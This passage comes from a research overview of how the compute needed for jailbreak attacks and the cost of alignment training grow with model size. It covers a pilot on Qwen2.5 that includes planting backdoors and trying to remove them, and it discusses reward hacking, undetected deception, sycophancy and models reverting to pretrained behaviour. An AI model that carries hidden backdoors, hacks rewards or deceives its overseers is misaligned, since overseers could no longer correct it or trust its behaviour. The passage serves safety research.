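Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast that human attackers, whose abilities they treated as fixed, would become less effective as models improved. They assumed a human score of 89.8%. With that score, the formula gives a success rate of about 50% against a model that scores 85%, 31% against one that matches the human, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

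If attackers improve as fast as their targets, though, δ stays the same and so does the predicted success rate. A forecast that holds the attacker fixed can therefore show defence overtaking attack when one that lets both sides improve would not. Stronger attack methods also shifted the curve in the attacker's favour. Four early Llama models from Meta were much more robust than the curve predicted from their scores, possibly because of their safety training.

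### Expensive and cheap attacks

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute three existing attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model, in units of 10¹² FLOP.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
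| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest. That accounts for most of the 20-fold increase for GCG, because each step of the attack runs the target model many times, which takes more compute when the model is larger.

An attacker who wants to save compute would choose the method that needs the least, which at 7 billion parameters uses about an eighteenth as much as GCG. The relevant attack curve is therefore the lowest one at each model size, and here it rises much more slowly than GCG's. Howe and colleagues' main chart uses only GCG, so it could make larger models look better protected than they are.

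Between the smallest and largest models, the compute needed for the most compute-efficient attack grew roughly as N^0.38, slower than the N^0.60 Canale found for defence compute on the spam task. If both rates applied to the same models, growth would favour the attacker. But the attack rate comes from chat models and the defence rate from spam classifiers, so combining them would not give a meaningful crossover. The attack rate also rests on only three model sizes, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to a defence.

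They also compared a model with 4 billion parameters with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training raised the compute needed for PAIR from 31.3 to 44.8 and for JailBroken from 21.2 to 24.5. It made the model easier to attack with GCG, which needs more compute than the other two. GCG never reached a 50% success rate against the original model within the attack budget, but it reached that rate against the safety-trained model at 189.

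With PAIR, the original model was more robust than the safety-trained model against attackers with little compute, but less robust against those with more. Ehghaghi and colleagues observed this crossover directly within the measured range because they ran the same attack on both models at different compute budgets.

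## Model capability and the cost of alignment training

Developers also have to compare the cost of making a model safe with their budget for it. The cost of alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, could grow more slowly or more quickly than the budget as models get larger. If it grows more quickly, the two curves will eventually cross, and developers will no longer be able to afford the same standard of safety. Canale, whose exponent for adversarial training appeared in the last section, proposes measuring the cost separately for each risk. In a pilot study, the cost grew more slowly than the budget for two risks, but this advantage seemed to disappear in the largest models.

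### Why the threshold is usually 1

For each risk, a researcher chooses a training method, a test and a target, such as at most 10% false answers. Canale models the amount of training a model needs to reach the target as

B = aN^α

where N is the model's size, which stands in for its capability, and a and α depend on the risk, the method and the test. If the budget is bN, alignment training takes up a share of it equal to (a/b)·N^(α−1). The share shrinks if α is below 1, stays the same if α is 1, and grows if α is above 1.

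The threshold of 1 assumes that the budget is proportional to N. If the budget grows as N^β, the threshold is β. Suppose developers set aside a fixed percentage of pretraining compute for safety. If they train every model on the same number of tokens, the safety budget is proportional to N, and the threshold is 1. If they follow Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, the budget grows as N², and even a cost with an exponent of 1.5 would take up a shrinking share of it. If the budget is a review team of fixed size, β is zero, and any cost with a positive exponent will eventually exceed it.

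The exponent also depends on the unit of cost. Training a model twice as large on the same example takes about twice the compute, so the exponent for compute is 1 higher than the exponent for examples. If a researcher instead counts the failures that a fixed search finds, and the cost of correcting each one grows as N^γ, the exponent for total cost is γ higher than the exponent for the number of failures.

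The cost reaches the budget at

N* = (b/a)^(1/(α−β))

and the logarithm of this is d/g again, with α − β as the slope difference. Suppose that alignment training takes up 1% of the budget at some reference size and that β is 1. With α at 1.5, it would take up the whole budget in models 10,000 times larger. With α at 1.15, the models would have to be about 20 trillion times larger.

### Why small models can underestimate later costs

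The total cost of correcting several risks is a sum of power laws. On logarithmic axes, such a sum gets steeper as models grow unless all its exponents are equal. To see this, let w be each risk's share of the total cost. The slope of the total is then the average of the exponents, weighted by those shares:

s = Σ wα

A risk with an above-average exponent grows faster than the total, so its share increases at the rate w(α − s) for each unit of ln N. A risk with a below-average exponent loses share at the rate given by the same expression. The slope therefore changes at the rate

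ds/d(ln N) = Σ wα(α − s) = Σ w(α − s)²

The two sums are equal because the weighted deviations from an average, w(α − s), add up to zero. The squares on the right can't be negative, so the slope never falls. In the long run it approaches the largest exponent.

The slope of a least-squares line is a weighted average of the curve's local slopes within the fitted range. When the exponents differ, this average is lower than the curve's slope at the top of the range, and the gap grows beyond it. The line therefore underestimates the cost of larger models, no matter how precisely the researcher measures the small ones.

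Canale gives an example with invented numbers. A small model's failures are 40% jailbreaks, 30% sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 20% reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 10% deception, with exponents of 0.6, 1, 1.15 and 1.3 respectively. The developers never detect the deception, so they correct only the other three. A line fitted to those three over an eightfold range of model sizes has a slope of 0.91, which suggests the cost is growing slightly more slowly than the budget.

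| Model size, as a multiple of the smallest | Local slope of the correction cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.96 |
| 21 | 1.00 |
| 2,600 | 1.09 |
| 2.6 billion | 1.14 |

The slope passes 1 at less than three times the largest fitted size and approaches 1.15, the exponent for reward hacking. The line misses the deception entirely and underestimates the correction cost by a factor of about two at about 300 times the largest fitted size, and by a factor of almost nine at 300,000 times.

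The early trend can even be the opposite of the later one. Canale's example assumes that every correction permanently uses up some of the model's capacity. If the model doubles in size after each round of corrections, the free share of its capacity rises from 53% to 61% over six rounds. It then falls, and by round 22 the model doesn't have enough free capacity for the next correction. If the exponent for reward hacking were 1 instead of 1.15, the free share would settle at 74%. These outcomes follow from the chosen exponents and are not forecasts.

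The bias reverses if some costs level off or disappear as models grow. For example, a search that makes 1,000 attempts can't find more than 1,000 failures, so the count flattens as the failure rate approaches 100%. The curve bends downwards, and a fit to small models overestimates costs for larger ones. Canale therefore recommends reporting the slope between the largest adjacent model sizes alongside the overall fit. If local slopes are rising, a finding that costs outgrow the budget is likely to hold for larger models, while a finding that they grow slightly more slowly is provisional. If local slopes are falling, the first finding is provisional and the second is likely to hold.

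The calculation also assumes that costs add up. If correcting one risk partly corrects another, the total is smaller than the sum.

### The pilot on Qwen2.5

Canale's preregistered pilot used the seven Qwen2.5 base models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It tested three risks with two-choice questions and calculated each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B.

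- For truthfulness, the target was at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.
- For stated dispositions, it was at most 5% risky answers to questions about matters such as seeking power or accepting correction.
- For sycophancy, a fictional user gave an opinion before asking a question, and the model's answer could match that opinion at most 55% of the time. The training taught the model to give the same answer as it had given without the user's introduction.

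Canale froze each model's weights and trained an adapter, a set of extra parameters equal to less than 2% of the model, using the same training recipe at every size. The cost was the number of training examples a model needed to meet the target at two checkpoints in a row without losing more than 2 percentage points on MMLU. Canale used three random seeds for each size up to 32 billion parameters and one at 72 billion.

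A separate test used five chat models with up to 14 billion parameters. Canale gave each one a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers, and then tried to remove it with safety training. The training examples included the trigger in one condition and left it out in the other, as if the developer didn't know about it.

The decision rule used 99% intervals so that the five analyses would all be right at once about 95% of the time. A cost counted as growing more slowly than the budget only if its whole interval was below 0.9, and as growing faster only if the whole interval was above 1.1. If the interval was entirely between those limits, the cost counted as keeping pace with the budget.

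| Risk | Exponent for compute | 99% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Slower than the budget |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Slower than the budget |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, known trigger | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, unknown trigger | Could not be estimated | – | Undetermined |

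When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models when the trigger was unknown.

One run had a large effect on the sycophancy estimate. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the runs at 14 and 32 billion. The exponent for models of 7 billion parameters and above was 1.22, which suggested that the number of examples needed was growing faster than the budget. After seeing this, Canale added two more runs at 72 billion, and both needed only 128 to 256 examples. The exponent for the larger models fell to 0.93, and the overall estimate fell to 0.83, with a 99% interval from 0.52 to 1.15.

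### Did costs rise faster in larger models?

The exponents for truthfulness and dispositions were higher when Canale left out the smaller models. The table gives 95% intervals where they are available. Only the first row was part of the preregistered analysis.

| Fit | Truthfulness | Stated dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) |
| 3 billion parameters and above | 0.18 | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.93) |
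| 7 billion and above | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.19) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.94) |
| Slope at 72 billion, from a curved fit | 1.15 (0.04 to 2.34) | 0.99 (0.63 to 1.33) |

For the largest models in the range, the training needed to correct either risk could be growing as fast as the budget. If so, a straight line fitted to the full range and extended beyond it would underestimate the training that larger models need.

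A mixture of power laws would produce rising slopes, but a simpler explanation for some of the rise is that the smallest model's high cost flattens the fitted line. That model lost general ability during training and met the target in only one of its six runs on these two risks. In a preregistered replication on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, both costs again grew more slowly than the budget. But leaving out the smallest model raised the exponent for dispositions from 0.30 to 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20).

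The truthfulness result also depends on each model's starting rate of false answers. Before correction, this rate fell from 53% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 12% in the largest, which was already close to the 10% target. When Canale changed the target to half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the result became undetermined. (The exponent under the original target is 0.09 here because this check did not require a second checkpoint.) The exponent for dispositions hardly changed, because the starting rate of risky answers was similar at every size.

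### How precisely each cost must be known

Canale also calculated how accurate the measurements would have to be to determine an exponent to within 0.1. For m model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over R factors of ten, the 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by

tσ/√S, where S = (R ln 10)² · m(m + 1)/[12(m − 1)]

Here σ is the scatter of the logarithm of cost around the fitted line, and t is the standard-error multiplier for that number of points.

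| Model sizes | Range of sizes | Half-width of the interval | Scatter allowed for a half-width of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100-fold | 0.87σ | 11% |
| 7 | 100-fold | 0.63σ | 16% |
| 8 | 160-fold | 0.52σ | 19% |

The pilot's measurements were much coarser than this, since many of its runs determined the number of examples needed only to within a factor of two, such as between 128 and 256. If the measurements scattered by a factor of 1.8, as the adversarial-training data did, a researcher would need about 75 runs at different sizes over a 100-fold range to determine the exponent to within 0.1.

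The choice of test questions adds another source of error, which extra training runs can't reduce. The pilot's 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 distinct questions. Accounting for that error widened the 99% interval for sycophancy to 0.30–1.49.

Even when an exponent is known to within 0.1, the predicted crossover may be very uncertain. If the estimate is 1.15, the true value could be 1.05 or 1.25. If alignment training takes 1% of the budget at the reference size, it would take the whole budget in models somewhere between 10⁸ and 10⁴⁰ times larger.

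### Safety and capability are not separate curves

A comparison between safety and capability is hard to interpret if the safety test partly measures capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, using 26 chat models. They scored each model's capability with the weighted combination of 12 benchmarks along which the models differed most, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse on that safety benchmark.

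| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, on recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI, on harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.67 |

The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was only 0.68, so TruthfulQA was at least as good a measure of capability as many of them. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could engage in "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

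The untrained Qwen2.5 models followed the same pattern. The larger ones gave fewer false answers but agreed with the user's stated opinion more often, in 61% of cases at 0.5 billion parameters and 96% at 72 billion. But a behaviour can get worse with scale without becoming harder to correct. Except in the one unusual run, the 72-billion model needed no more examples to correct its sycophancy than the 14- and 32-billion models did.

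The relationship between safety and capability can also change direction. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared successive sizes within 14 model families, including Qwen2.5. Among the smaller models, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, rose. Above a certain size, which varied by family, both scores rose. A forecaster who had fitted only the smaller models would have predicted that truthfulness would keep falling as reasoning improved.

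A small sample of models can make two safety goals appear to conflict when they don't. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more likely to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. The correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

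The choice of safety test also matters. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to each other. Sharing a scoring format was a better predictor of similar rankings than sharing a subject.

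This last finding is relevant to the pilot because all three corrections used the same two-choice format. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. The models may have learned something general about safe answers, or may have partly adapted to the format. Either way, adding up the separate costs would overstate the total.

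Canale suggests reporting each safety trend both as measured and after removing the part that a capability score predicts. The pilot didn't do this, and used MMLU only to check that the corrections had not damaged the model.

### From small adapters to frontier training

The pilot shows that researchers can use a single recipe to measure how much training it takes to change a finished base model's multiple-choice answers across a 144-fold range of model sizes. Its 67 planned runs took only 68 GPU hours. The pilot did not test whether the models would also behave differently when writing freely or acting as agents.

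The pilot also counted only training, although evaluation took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. It left out the work of finding the failures too. The backdoor results suggest that finding failures could take more work than removing them, because removal was quick only when the developer already knew the trigger. AI could reduce the human part of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data for ten kinds of failure. The best methods significantly reduced those failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

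An exponent also applies to only one training method, and a better method can greatly change how much alignment training a model needs. Anthropic reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 5% by combining training on a written set of principles with ordinary fine-tuning. A comparison method reduced it only to 48%.

The effect of a method can reverse at larger scales. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied training models to answer consistently, the general approach Canale used against sycophancy. This training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the ten runs on models with 70 billion, where the average rate rose. The larger models responded better than the smaller ones for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly. A cost curve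 fitted to the smaller models would not have predicted either change.

Frontier models also go through far more training than the models in the pilot. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models' tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour grew stronger with model size and the amount of pretraining data. A correction that lasts for two checkpoints in a small experiment may therefore not survive later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier studies of another method, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI, had not tested whether its benefits extend to frontier models or persist through the training that teaches models to reason.
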